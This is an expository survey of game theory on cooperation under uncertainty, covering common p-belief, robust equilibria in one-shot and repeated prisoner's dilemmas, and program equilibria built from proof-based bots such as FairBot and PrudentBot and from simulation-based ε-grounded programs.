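A hundred levels of knowledge can thus be a poor substitute for common knowledge. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) introduced a better one, called common p-belief. A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does so, and so on without end. Like common knowledge, this involves infinitely many levels, but each requires only confidence p instead of knowledge.

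Common p-belief can be checked without going through infinitely many levels of belief. An event is p-evident if, whenever it occurs, every player gives it probability at least p. A fact is common p-belief exactly when some p-evident event has occurred in which every player gives the fact probability at least p. In the example with 1% errors, the arrival of the first two messages is such an event for p = 1/3. When both have arrived, Ann knows it, and Bob gives it a probability of at least 49.75%. It is then common 1/3-belief that both players are conditional cooperators, which is enough for cooperation. But this never becomes common 1/2-belief, however many more messages arrive. The event required would have to begin at some number of messages, and at that number one player would think it slightly more likely than not that the exchange had stopped one message earlier.

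Players do much better with a simpler exchange of messages. *Coordination in an email game without ``almost common knowledge''* (2003) adds a mediator who informs the two players symmetrically, and finds that they can coordinate on the risky action if messages fail rarely enough. Suppose a mediator sends each player one message saying that both are conditional cooperators, and each message has an independent 1% chance of being lost. A player who receives the message is 99% sure that the other did too, so the fact is common 99%-belief when both messages arrive. The players then cooperate even if the cost is 90% of the benefit, although neither knows for certain that the other received the message.

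Whether common p-belief is close enough to common knowledge depends on the equilibrium. An equilibrium is strict if each player would lose by changing her action alone. Every strict equilibrium has a threshold p below 1 at which each player still prefers to play her part if she assigns at least probability p to the others playing theirs. In *Refinements and higher-order beliefs*, Kajii and Morris (2020) state Monderer and Samet's theorem that all strict equilibria survive when it is very likely that the payoffs are common p-belief with p close to 1. An equilibrium with a lower threshold can survive with a lower p.

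Iterated p-belief is weaker than common p-belief, which requires that everyone believes that everyone believes the fact. It follows one chain at a time, such as Ann believing that Bob believes that Ann believes the fact, each with probability at least p. *Approximate Common Knowledge Revisited* shows that for any p between 1/2 and 1, a fact can almost always be iterated p-belief without ever being common r-belief for an r above 1/2, even if r is lower than p. Confidence along each separate chain therefore doesn't guarantee that players can act together when their threshold is above 1/2.

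### How likely doubts must be

An outsider may know a game's probable payoffs without knowing what the players believe about each other's beliefs. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, ask which equilibria survive in that case. They call an equilibrium robust if every game in which the players almost certainly have the original payoffs, and know their own payoffs, has an equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour. The players' information can take any form, and in the unlikely cases where the payoffs differ from the original, they can be anything.

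Their main condition is that the players' thresholds add up to less than 1. If an event has probability 1 − η and both players have the threshold p, the event is common p-belief with probability at least

1 − η(1 − p)/(1 − 2p).

At p = 1/3, the fraction (1 − p)/(1 − 2p) equals 2. So if there is a 1% chance that something is wrong with the payoffs, two conditional cooperators can still cooperate at least 98% of the time, however their information is structured. At p = 0.45 the fraction is 5.5, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1/2. If the thresholds add up to 1 or more, a fact can be almost certain in advance yet never become common p-belief, as in the email game.

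Almost all games with two players and two actions have exactly one robust equilibrium. If such a game has two equilibria in which nobody randomizes, the risk-dominant one is robust. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action a player prefers if she thinks the other player is equally likely to take either action. Between conditional cooperators, mutual cooperation is risk-dominant if c is less than half of b. In the ordinary single-round prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium and is robust, so small doubts about payoffs do not sustain cooperation.

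With three players, even a game's only equilibrium can fail. In an example by Kajii and Morris, three players stand in a ring. Each can take a safe 1/4 or choose heads or tails, which earns 1 if her choice differs from the next player's, −1 if it matches and 0 if the next player plays safe. The only equilibrium is for everyone to play safe. But suppose that in some rare case one player must choose heads. The player before her will choose tails if she thinks this case is more than 5/8 likely. That gives the third player a reason to choose heads, and the reasoning continues around the ring until nobody plays safe in any of the possible cases.

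The guarantee of 98% cooperation requires a common prior, meaning that the players' beliefs differ only because they have different information. Kajii and Morris describe two players who disagree from the start about which positions in a long chain are likely. At almost every position, each thinks the pair is probably one step closer to the end where something is wrong. Both are nearly certain beforehand that nothing is wrong, yet that is never common p-belief, even for a small p. Such players could decide not to cooperate even with a threshold well below 1/3.

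Doubts also do this kind of damage only if they are correlated between players. Kajii and Morris show in their survey that strict equilibria survive if each player is unusual independently of the other. This is why independent slips in 1% of moves raised the trigger strategy's threshold for δ only from 1/3 to about 0.342.

### Repeated games

Correlated doubts raise that threshold much more. *Robustness to incomplete information in repeated games* (Chassang and Takahashi, 2011) extends the test to repeated games. In the paper's leading example, chance draws a whole number from 1 to L in each round. Ann sees the number, while Bob sees either that number or one less, with equal probability. If the number is L, Ann gains so much from defecting that she is certain to do so. Otherwise the payoffs are the usual ones. When L is large, the temptation is rare, and the players agree up to any chosen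 level of belief that the round is very probably normal. But if Bob sees L − 1, he thinks there is an even chance that Ann is tempted. If that makes him defect, Ann must worry about his defecting when she sees L − 1, and so on down to 1.

A round with the trigger strategy has the following values under the running payoffs, counting all later rounds. If both cooperate, each gets 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects alone gets 3, one who cooperates alone gets −1, and two defectors get 0. A player who gives probability q to the other cooperating should cooperate if

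2q/(1 − δ) − (1 − q) ≥ 3q, or q ≥ (1 − δ)/(2δ).

At δ = 1/3, she must be certain that the other player will cooperate. At δ = 1/2 she needs only even odds, and at δ = 0.9 less than 6%. Because her odds in the chain are no better than even, Chassang and Takahashi find that the trigger strategy is robust only for δ above 1/2. Between 1/3 and 1/2, it is an equilibrium if the payoffs are common knowledge, but rare, correlated temptations to defect can destroy it.

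The trigger strategy's weakness is that it punishes both players. A player who cooperates while the other defects loses 1 and then suffers the same endless defection as the offender, so she has a strong motive to defect first if she fears the other will defect. Chassang and Takahashi propose selective punishment instead. A player who defects alone must then cooperate while the other defects for one or more rounds, and then both return to cooperation. The table compares the strategies at δ = 0.4, with selective punishment lasting one round.

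| Own move and other's move | Trigger strategy | Selective punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, other cooperates | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Defect, other cooperates | 3 | 3.13 |
| Cooperate, other defects | −1 | 0.73 |
| Defect, other defects | 0 | 0 |

A player using a trigger strategy has to be 75% sure that the other will cooperate before it is worth cooperating herself. With selective punishment, cooperating is better whatever the other does, because a player whose partner defects will be compensated in the next round, so doubt about the other gives her no reason to defect. Under the running example's payoffs, a suitable selective punishment works for every δ above 1/3, so requiring robustness to this doubt does not narrow the range of δ that supports cooperation.

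Cooperation can fail entirely if a player loses more by cooperating alone. If S is −2 instead of −1 and δ is still 0.4, the trigger strategy remains an equilibrium, because its condition does not depend on S. But no arrangement could compensate a player for cooperating alone. She gives up 2 by doing so, and the most she could expect from the next round on, without pushing the other player below the 0 he can guarantee himself, is about 4.17, which is worth only 1.67 now. Chassang and Takahashi prove that permanent defection is then the only robust equilibrium. When such compensation is possible, nearly every equilibrium payoff under common knowledge can also be achieved in a robust equilibrium.

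Chassang and Takahashi adapt Kajii and Morris's test to repeated games. Applied to the payoffs of a single round, the test would always select mutual defection, so they add the value of future play to those payoffs. The equilibrium must also pass after every possible history, including during punishments. Future disturbances slightly change the value of future play in every round, even normal ones. Chassang and Takahashi therefore use a stricter test, which an equilibrium passes only if it survives both small payoff changes that happen almost always and large ones that happen rarely.

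Their results also depend on disturbances being independent from round to round, or on private information about them becoming public soon enough. If a player can keep this information private for a long time, she can build a reputation, as in the 1982 model, and permanent defection may no longer be an equilibrium. The common prior matters less here than in single-round games. Selective punishment at δ = 0.4 makes the prescribed move best whatever the other player does, so it works even between players with very different priors.

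### An uncertain last round

Backward induction requires the players to have common knowledge of exactly when the game ends. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games When the Number of Stages is not Commonly Known*, proves that an exponentially small departure from common knowledge of the length is enough to allow cooperation. In his model, the players always know the number of rounds to within a fixed margin. With probability 1 − ε they know it exactly, know that they know it, and so on for a number of levels proportional to the length of the game. Large deviations from the expected length are exponentially unlikely.

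The experiment in *Finitely repeated prisoners’ dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) uses a simple version of the idea. Each of two players receives a signal about the length of the game. One player's signal is the true number of rounds, and the other's is five lower. Both players know this, but neither knows which signal they received.

Suppose Ann's signal is 20 and the pair has cooperated for 19 rounds. If round 20 is the last, Bob's signal was 15, so he has known the true length since round 15 passed and will defect now. If the game lasts 25 rounds, his signal is 25 and he will cooperate. With the running payoffs, if Ann cooperates in round 20, she loses 1 if the game ends there. If it goes on, she earns 2 in each of five rounds and 3 by defecting in round 25, a total of 13. If she defects in round 20, she earns 0 if the game ends there and 3 if it goes on. She should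 therefore cooperate if she thinks the longer game has a probability of at least 1/11. If Bob knows that round 20 is the last, he has a reason to wait until then to defect, because Ann will still be cooperating. Both therefore cooperate in every round except the last, when only one does. Constant defection is also an equilibrium, but many subjects in the experiment kept cooperating.

The longer games can be very unlikely. If each player is equally likely to get either signal, Ann's condition holds as long as a game of 25 rounds is at least a tenth as likely as one of 20. The probability can keep falling tenfold with every five extra rounds, so a game 50 rounds longer may be ten billion times less likely. But the probability must never reach zero, because if both players knew of a longest possible length, a player whose signal matched it would know exactly when the game ended, and backward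 induction would start again from there.

Neyman's theorem covers many outcomes besides cooperation. With a small enough departure from common knowledge, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can come close to any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what she can guarantee herself. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* had shown this only for Nash equilibria, which, unlike subgame-perfect ones, can rely on threats that a player would not want to carry out.

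### Beliefs at very high levels

Weinstein and Yildiz reach a less reassuring conclusion about prediction in *A structure theorem for rationalizability with application to robust predictions of refinements*. An action is rationalizable if a rational player could choose it while believing that the others are rational, that they believe the same of everyone else, and so on. Many games have several such actions, and economists often narrow them down with further conditions. Weinstein and Yildiz show that if the possible payoffs and beliefs are varied enough, slightly different beliefs can make any one of those actions the only rationalizable one. Beliefs count as slightly different if they nearly match for the first so many levels of beliefs about beliefs, even if they differ completely at higher levels.

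Weinstein and Yildiz (2013), in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, extend this to repeated games. For any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what she can guarantee herself, some small change in the players' beliefs makes those payoffs the only rationalizable ones. In the running game with a high enough δ, one small change therefore leaves permanent defection as the only possibility, and another leaves only full cooperation. An observer who knows the first fifty levels of two players' beliefs still cannot tell whether they will cooperate or defect. An earlier draft, *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability in Infinite-Horizon Games*, adds that the changed beliefs can come from a finite set of possible beliefs with a common prior, so the players need not disagree from the start.

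This seems to conflict with Kajii and Morris's finding that mutual cooperation between conditional cooperators is robust when c is less than half of b, because the two results measure the size of a doubt differently. Kajii and Morris require trouble to be improbable before the players receive any information. Weinstein and Yildiz start from a player with given beliefs, however rare such a player is.

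The difference shows in a much worse version of the email exchange, where 60% of players are defectors, 60% of messages are lost, and c is still a third of b. A player who gets no reply now sees only a 29% chance that the other received the last message, which is below 1/3. Players therefore defect however many messages they have exchanged, and even two conditional cooperators whose first hundred messages all arrive will defect. Yet on the first hundred or so levels, their beliefs that both are conditional cooperators match those of a pair with 1% errors who have exchanged as many messages and can cooperate. Kajii and Morris's guarantee does not cover this case, because most players are defectors. Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem does, even though two conditional cooperators would get through a hundred messages less than once in 10³⁹ attempts.

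## Programs that cooperate by matching or proving

Two players may still doubt what the other knows, however many messages they exchange. They can avoid this doubt in a program game, where each player submits a computer program to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each program receives the other's source code, then cooperates or defects, and the players collect the payoffs. A program that never stops running usually counts as defecting. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that neither player could earn more by changing only their own program.

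Each player submits a program without seeing the other's, and each program then reads the other's code before choosing a move. A player's choice of program can therefore affect the other program's move, and a causal reasoner has to take that effect into account. In Hofstadter's single round, a player's choice was only evidence about the other player's move. Submitting a program is also like choosing a policy in advance, because the player can't revise it after it has read the other's code.

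### Exact copies

Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Rubinstein and the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz later used the same program, and Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004. For the comparison, the program needs a copy of its own code, which it can produce by quining, a standard trick for writing programs that print their own code.

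Two copies of this program cooperate, and each player earns 2. If one player submits anything else, the program defects and that player earns at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. Cooperation doesn't require future rounds or any similarity between the players beyond submitting the same text. The program also never cooperates with one that defects against it, a property that *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls being unexploitable.

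Rubinstein and Tennenholtz both proved a folk theorem with programs of this kind. Two players can reach a pair of payoffs in a program equilibrium if some pair of strategies yields it and each player gets at least what she can guarantee herself, which here is 0. Suppose Bob's program always cooperates with Ann's, Ann's cooperates with Bob's with probability 3/4, and both defect against any other code. Ann then earns 2.25 on average and Bob 1.25, the same unequal payoffs that doubts about "crazy" types could support in a long repeated game. Ann could get 8/3 by cooperating only a third of the time, which would leave Bob with 0. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium, because no program earns more than 0 against one that always defects.

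The exact-match program fails as soon as the two texts differ. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* gives the example of a programmer who adds an irrelevant comment.<br>

As that 2016 paper points out, the original program defects against the changed one, even though the two would behave alike. If two players each pick independently from ten equally likely wordings, they match one time in ten and earn 0.2 on average. They could instead list several acceptable programs, but Barasz and colleagues object that such a list only assumes a fixed group of cooperators. The exact-match program never earns −1, so the only harm from its brittleness is lost cooperation.

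### Cooperating on proof

A more flexible program would work out what the other program does. It could run the other's code, but two programs that simply run each other never finish, so simulation-based programs need a way to avoid this. Barasz and colleagues use proofs instead. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.

FairBot looks for its proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so Peano arithmetic can express statements about what a program does. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. It is unexploitable as long as Peano arithmetic is sound, meaning it proves only true statements.

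The outcome is harder to see when two FairBots play each other. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem determines which occurs. The theorem states that if a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic proves "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it also proves P.

Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If Peano arithmetic proves P, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and P will be true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

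If it is provable that programs will cooperate whenever there is a proof that they will, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) outlines how this works for programs that cooperate when they find such a proof.

1. Logicians can construct a sentence Ψ that means "if Ψ has a proof, then the programs cooperate". Ψ refers to itself in much the same way as a program that prints its own code.
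2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has one. Together with Ψ, this gives a proof that the programs cooperate.
3. The programs act on such a proof. So if Ψ has a proof, the programs cooperate.
4. This is exactly what Ψ means, so the reasoning so far is itself a proof of Ψ. It follows that the programs cooperate.

Two FairBots don't need the same code to cooperate. Each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, and a proof that both cooperate would satisfy both conditions, so Löb's theorem applies to the pair. They can therefore cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and, under some conditions, even if they use different formal systems.

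Two FairBots are also in equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) divides the argument into two parts, that the programs cooperate with each other and that neither player can gain by deviating. The second part holds because FairBot can't be exploited. A player facing it can never get 3, and 2 is the next best payoff.

Barasz and colleagues see their result as formalizing some of the intuitions behind superrationality. Hofstadter wanted his players to grasp an endless regress of mutual reliance in one step, and Löb's theorem lets programs do this. But a FairBot checks the other program's code instead of assuming that the program reasons as it does, and the FairBot's author needs no view on whether correlation is a reason to act.

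### PrudentBot

FairBot earns 2 against an unconditional cooperator, although it could earn 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and defects against a constant defector. PrudentBot defects against an unconditional cooperator, which fails the second condition, but cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. Like FairBot, it is unexploitable.

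The second test needs a stronger formal system than the first. To prove that FairBot defects against a constant defector, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot finds no proof that the defector cooperates. But if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that a constant defector cooperates. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so it can't rule this out. PrudentBot therefore runs its second test in Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The first test still runs in Peano arithmetic alone, where Löb's theorem leads to cooperation as before.

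PrudentBot also has to check how the other program treats a third party. Barasz and colleagues consider modal agents, programs that act only on what they can prove about the other program's behavior. If a modal agent checks only how the other program treats the agent itself, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return, as an unconditional cooperator would. The agent cannot distinguish FairBot from the unconditional cooperator, so it must cooperate with both.

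Barasz and colleagues illustrate why exploiting an unconditional cooperator can be reasonable by comparing it to a cold virus. The virus could "defect" by mutating into something that puts you in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. Few people would infect their friends to help it in return. The example works because most people don't care about the virus's welfare. Someone who did would have different payoffs and might no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma.

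No program does best against every opponent, because an opponent can be written to punish any feature of a program's code. For example, an opponent could cooperate with everything except PrudentBot, or reward programs for cooperating with constant defectors. Barasz and colleagues consider such opponents unlikely to arise naturally, but they found no satisfactory definition of an optimal program even among modal agents.

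### Proofs of limited length

FairBot and PrudentBot as described cannot run on a real computer. No program can always determine whether a statement has a proof, so a search for one might never end. Critch and colleagues study programs that limit the search. Their DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", checks every proof of up to k characters and defects if none shows that the other program cooperates. DUPOC is a FairBot with a limited proof search, and k can represent how much reasoning a superrational player can do.

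A tight limit on proof length can rule out proofs of even simple facts. A proof that a constant program always makes the same move wouldn't fit in ten characters, but it would easily fit in a billion, or about 200,000 pages.

Two DUPOCs cooperate if k is large enough, although they seem to need an endless proof, since each must prove that the other will prove that it will prove, and so on. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, roughly 95% guessed that the search would run out and the programs would defect. Their cooperation follows from a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Critch had proved earlier. If the system can prove, for all large k, that a proof of cooperation within k characters would make the programs cooperate, then it can prove cooperation for every k above some threshold.

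The proof fits into the budget because a single general argument covers all large values of k. Applying it to a particular k mainly requires writing down k, and the number of digits grows only with the logarithm of k, so the budget grows faster than the proof. A thousandfold increase in the budget adds just three digits.

Two identical DUPOCs both cooperate and earn 2 if their reasoning budget is large enough. Otherwise both defect and earn 0, so tightening the limit doesn't reduce cooperation gradually. The theorem shows that a large enough budget exists but doesn't give its size. In Neyman's finite games, limited memory helped cooperation by stopping players from counting rounds, but here a tight limit can only prevent the programs from finding the proof they need to cooperate.

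The argument also works when the programs act partly at random. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that cooperates with probability q if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates with probability at least q. With a large budget, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. At q = 0.95, they both cooperate at least 90% of the time, and each player earns 1.9 on average.

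The same logic can produce mutual defection when defecting is the action that requires a proof. CUPOD, or "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the other program defects, so it never defects against a program that cooperates with it. But a proof that two CUPODs defect would make them defect, so for large k such a proof exists, and each earns 0.

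Even specialists can misjudge these programs. Critch and colleagues describe one that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects", and say it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that, with a large enough budget, the program defects against every program. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. A proof that the program defects would therefore also prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects", which would make the program defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, whatever the other program does.

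### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, but could not prove it. The programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they make opposite moves but does not prove it. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs does not swap them inside the proof checker, so one program's proof might be longer than the other's.

Duclaux and colleagues solve the problem by building a proof system in which the swap changes nothing. They add two symbols to Peano arithmetic, one for each move, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the two symbols then turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length.

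Swapping cooperation and defection turns DUPOC into CUPOD and vice versa, so the two programs must make opposite moves against each other. DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it must be the one that defects. It earns 3 and CUPOD earns −1, whatever the budget k. The proof holds for this proof system, which Duclaux and colleagues designed to be symmetric, but does not automatically carry over to others. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies each step.

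### Why failure is hard to prove

A program that finds a proof can show it to others, but a failed search produces nothing comparable, and a proof that no short proof exists may itself be long.

Duclaux and colleagues demonstrate this with a contrary program. It searches for a proof, within k symbols, that it defects against a copy of itself. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false, so it defects. If every failed search could be proved to fail within the same k symbols, there would be a short proof that the program defects, which is what the search failed to find. Some failures must therefore take more than k symbols to prove.

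This matters whenever a program cooperates because its own search has failed. Suppose a program defects if it finds a proof that its opponent is literally CUPOD, and otherwise cooperates. Against DUPOC its search fails, so it cooperates. DUPOC will cooperate too if it can prove this, but the proof must show, within k symbols, that a search of budget k fails. If such a proof exists, both programs earn 2. Otherwise DUPOC defects and earns 3, while the other program gets −1.

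Nobody knows whether the proof is short enough for DUPOC to find. Duclaux and colleagues show that if DUPOC found it, its formal system could also prove, in about k symbols, that no proof of up to about k symbols ends in a contradiction. The system can prove this for any particular k by checking every case, but the resulting proof is enormously long. The logicians Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák proved a lower limit on the length of such proofs, but it is too low to rule out one of about k symbols.

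PrudentBot has the same difficulty when its budget is limited. Its second test is whether the other program defects against a constant defector, and DUPOC does so only because its search fails. The table gives the row program's payoff when the budget is large and all programs use the same proof system. Where a cell has two values, the outcome depends on whether the budget is large enough for a proof that a search fails.

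| | Unconditional cooperator | Constant defector | DUPOC | CUPOD | Limited PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 or 2 |
| CUPOD | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 or 0 |
| Limited PrudentBot | 3 | 0 | 0 or 2 | 0 or 3 | 0 or 2 |

So it is unknown whether two limited PrudentBots cooperate even with each other. The original PrudentBot avoids the problem by running its second test in a stronger system. A limited version might avoid it the same way, because the weaker system's consistency would then be an axiom and wouldn't need a long proof. Duclaux and colleagues use a single system for all their programs, so the only remedy there is a larger budget.

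Duclaux and colleagues' full table of outcomes covers twelve programs, eight of which they use in their main analysis. They determined the outcomes of 69 of the 78 possible pairings, which include each program paired with itself. The other nine outcomes depend on the length of proofs about failed searches. Duclaux and colleagues assume by default that these proofs do not fit, and they repeat their analysis under the opposite assumption.

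### Do differently built programs cooperate?

Players who write their programs separately may choose different methods as well as different wordings. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) tests whether four programs designed for robust cooperation also cooperate with one another. The first two are PrudentBot and FairBot, which is a DUPOC with no limit on proof length. The third, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". The fourth cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move.

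All four programs cooperate with one another, and every pair is an equilibrium. The others cooperate with the simulating program because facing it is much like facing a copy of themselves. If DUPOC cooperates, the simulating program does too, so a proof that the simulating program cooperates would again be self-fulfilling. CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem here, because "If I cooperate, the other program cooperates" follows directly from the simulating program's code.

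The simulating program cooperates with a constant defector with probability ε, so a PrudentBot that accepts only programs certain to defect in that case would defect against it. With ε = 0.05, PrudentBot would then earn 0.15 on average, while the simulating program would lose 0.05. Oesterheld therefore lets PrudentBot accept any program that provably defects against a constant defector with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is no higher than 1 − ε.

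The exact-match program defects against all four because their code differs from its own. They defect in response, except that the simulating program occasionally cooperates.

Oesterheld finds these results reassuring, since players can reach cooperation without agreeing on a method. But his proofs don't consider how long the programs must search for a proof. Critch and colleagues show that DUPOC and CIMCIC still cooperate with each other when their proof searches have finite but large limits. The outcome when a PrudentBot with a limited search plays either of them is an open question if all use the same proof system. Cooperation among the four programs is therefore better established for those that only check how the other program acts toward them than for PrudentBot, which also tries to exploit unconditional cooperators.

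### Programs that resist proof

A program may cooperate reliably even though nobody can prove that it does. Critch and colleagues mention "spaghetti code", which is so tangled that a limited search cannot analyze it. DUPOC defects against such a program however cooperative it is. This protects DUPOC's author from earning −1, but two players who intend to cooperate and whose programs are tangled could both end up with 0.

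Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this, because it rewards players for writing programs that others can understand. Against DUPOC, a program that provably cooperates earns 2, while any other earns at most 0. The incentive works only if players can choose how readable their programs are. Duclaux and colleagues note that users can often query a large language model without seeing its internal workings. They also describe a wide gap between such models and their own small programs.

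Even readable code can take too long to analyze. DUPOC searches for a proof by going through all possible texts in alphabetical order, and an alphabet of 100 characters allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ different 1,000-character texts. Checking a proof is much faster than finding one, so Critch and colleagues suggest putting the known proof of mutual cooperation first in the search. Both programs would then finish in a fraction of a second. But the players would have to prepare a suitable proof in advance, and it might not fit a program that works differently. Heuristic searches could handle a wider variety of programs, but more slowly.

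Barasz and colleagues acknowledge another artificial assumption, that players exchange code with perfect reliability. A proof applies only to the code a player displays. Suppose the other player displays a FairBot but runs a constant defector with probability 1 − q. Submitting a FairBot then does better than constant defection only if q is above 1/3, by the same calculation as for two conditional cooperators.

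Critch and colleagues reply that ordinary game theory also relies on transparency. To play a Nash equilibrium in a single round, players must learn what the others will do, and whatever gives them this knowledge might also let them reveal their plans or commitments. They also draft a statement that two institutions could sign, declaring that each has inspected the other and will cooperate once it is sure that the other will. Barasz and colleagues are more cautious about applying their theorems to companies and governments.

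The reply has some force, but a player in a Nash equilibrium only has to know the other's move. A player in a program equilibrium also has to know how the other's program would respond to different code, because that response makes defection unprofitable. Someone who has seen another player cooperate many times may predict the next move well and still know very little about how that player's program would respond to different code.

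## Programs that cooperate by simulating each other

DUPOC defects against any program whose cooperation it cannot prove, even one that would have cooperated. Running the other program is a more direct way to find out what it does. The simplest program that takes this approach copies the other program's move.

If Bob knows that Ann has submitted this program, his best reply is a program that cooperates. But if both players submit it, neither program ever makes a move. Ann's program starts running Bob's, which starts running Ann's, and each run has to wait for the next one to finish. Both programs therefore count as defecting, and each player earns 0.

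Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, breaks the loop with randomness. His ε-grounded FairBot, or the grounded program for short, cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. This is the simulating program that also cooperates with FairBot.

Suppose both players submit this program. At each level, the chain of runs stops with probability ε, so it reaches n nested runs with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. This probability shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The average number of nested runs is the sum of (1 − ε)ⁿ over all n from 1 upwards, or (1 − ε)/ε. At ε = 0.05, the average is 19, and about 0.6% of chains reach 100.

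The innermost program always cooperates, and each program outside it copies the move of the program it ran. Both players' programs therefore always cooperate, and each player earns 2. Chance affects only how long the simulations take.

### A repeated game played in thought

To see whether Bob could do better with another program, let y be the probability that his program cooperates with Ann's grounded program. Hers then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)y. Bob receives 3 whenever her program cooperates and pays 1 whenever his does, so he expects

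3[ε + (1 − ε)y] − y = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)y.

A constant defector has y = 0 and earns 3ε, or 0.15 at ε = 0.05, while a program that always cooperates with Ann's program earns 2. If ε is at most 2/3, no value of y earns more than 2, so two grounded programs are in equilibrium. Oesterheld adds that the players can use different values of ε, as long as neither exceeds 2/3 and at least one is above 0.

The chain of runs resembles a repeated game. The innermost run is round 1, the run that contains it is round 2, and so on, and the move in the actual match is the last round. After each round there is another with probability 1 − ε. The grounded program plays tit for tat in this game.

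Only the last round counts toward a player's payoff. Round t is the last with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), so a player's expected payoff is ε times her expected total in an ordinary repeated game with δ = 1 − ε. In that repeated game, a constant defector gets a total of 3 against tit for tat, so her expected payoff here is 3ε. Two players who always cooperate get 2/ε each in the repeated game, so their expected payoff here is 2. Requiring ε to be at most 2/3 is therefore the same as requiring δ to be at least 1/3.

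Backward induction cannot begin in this game because a program cannot defect in the last round alone. The last round is always the actual match, where the program receives the same input as in a simulation.

Oesterheld applies the same construction to other two-player games. It can turn any repeated-game strategy that depends only on the other player's last move into a program. The program inherits properties of the strategy, such as how much an opponent can exploit it. Tit for tat loses 1 in total to a constant defector, so the grounded program based on it loses ε. A smaller ε reduces this loss but lengthens the chain of simulations.

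### Judging programs by what they do

The grounded program responds only to the other program's behaviour, so it treats two programs that behave alike the same way, even if their code differs. The method also works on code that is too complex to prove things about, such as a large neural network, as long as the grounded program can run it.

A grounded program's response is also proportionate to how often the other program cooperates. If the other program cooperates 95% of the time, a grounded program with ε = 0.05 cooperates slightly more than 95% of the time, and both players earn about 1.9. A proof-based program that cooperates only when the other program is certain to cooperate would defect.

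Judging programs by their text is riskier than simulating them. In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview, Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained such words and defected anyway. He also says that "robust" still has no formal definition in this work, unlike Nash equilibrium.

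Like FairBot, the grounded program does not exploit unconditional cooperators. Oesterheld is not sure how serious a flaw this is, because a player may have submitted an unconditional cooperator as part of a larger plan. Suppose, for example, that Bob picks his program at random from a sequence. The first program always cooperates, and each later program cooperates only if Ann's program cooperates with the one before it. Bob picks the first program with probability ε, and each later program is 1 − ε times as likely as the one before it.

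If Ann's program defects only against the bottom rung, she gains 1 with probability ε. But the program on the second rung then defects against hers, so she loses 3 with probability ε(1 − ε). Exploiting the unconditional cooperator therefore does not raise her expected payoff if ε is at most 2/3, the same limit as for the grounded program. However, Oesterheld expects tournaments to contain many more badly written programs than ladders, so a player who wants to win one should usually exploit programs that cooperate unconditionally.

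### Misreading a simulation

Suppose a grounded program misreads the result of a simulation with probability 1%, taking cooperation for defection or the reverse. Let x be the probability that each of two such programs cooperates. A program cooperates if it does so outright, if it correctly reads cooperation, or if it misreads defection, so

x = ε + (1 − ε)[0.99x + 0.01(1 − x)].

Each player earns 2x. The table also shows how much a grounded program loses on average to a constant defector.

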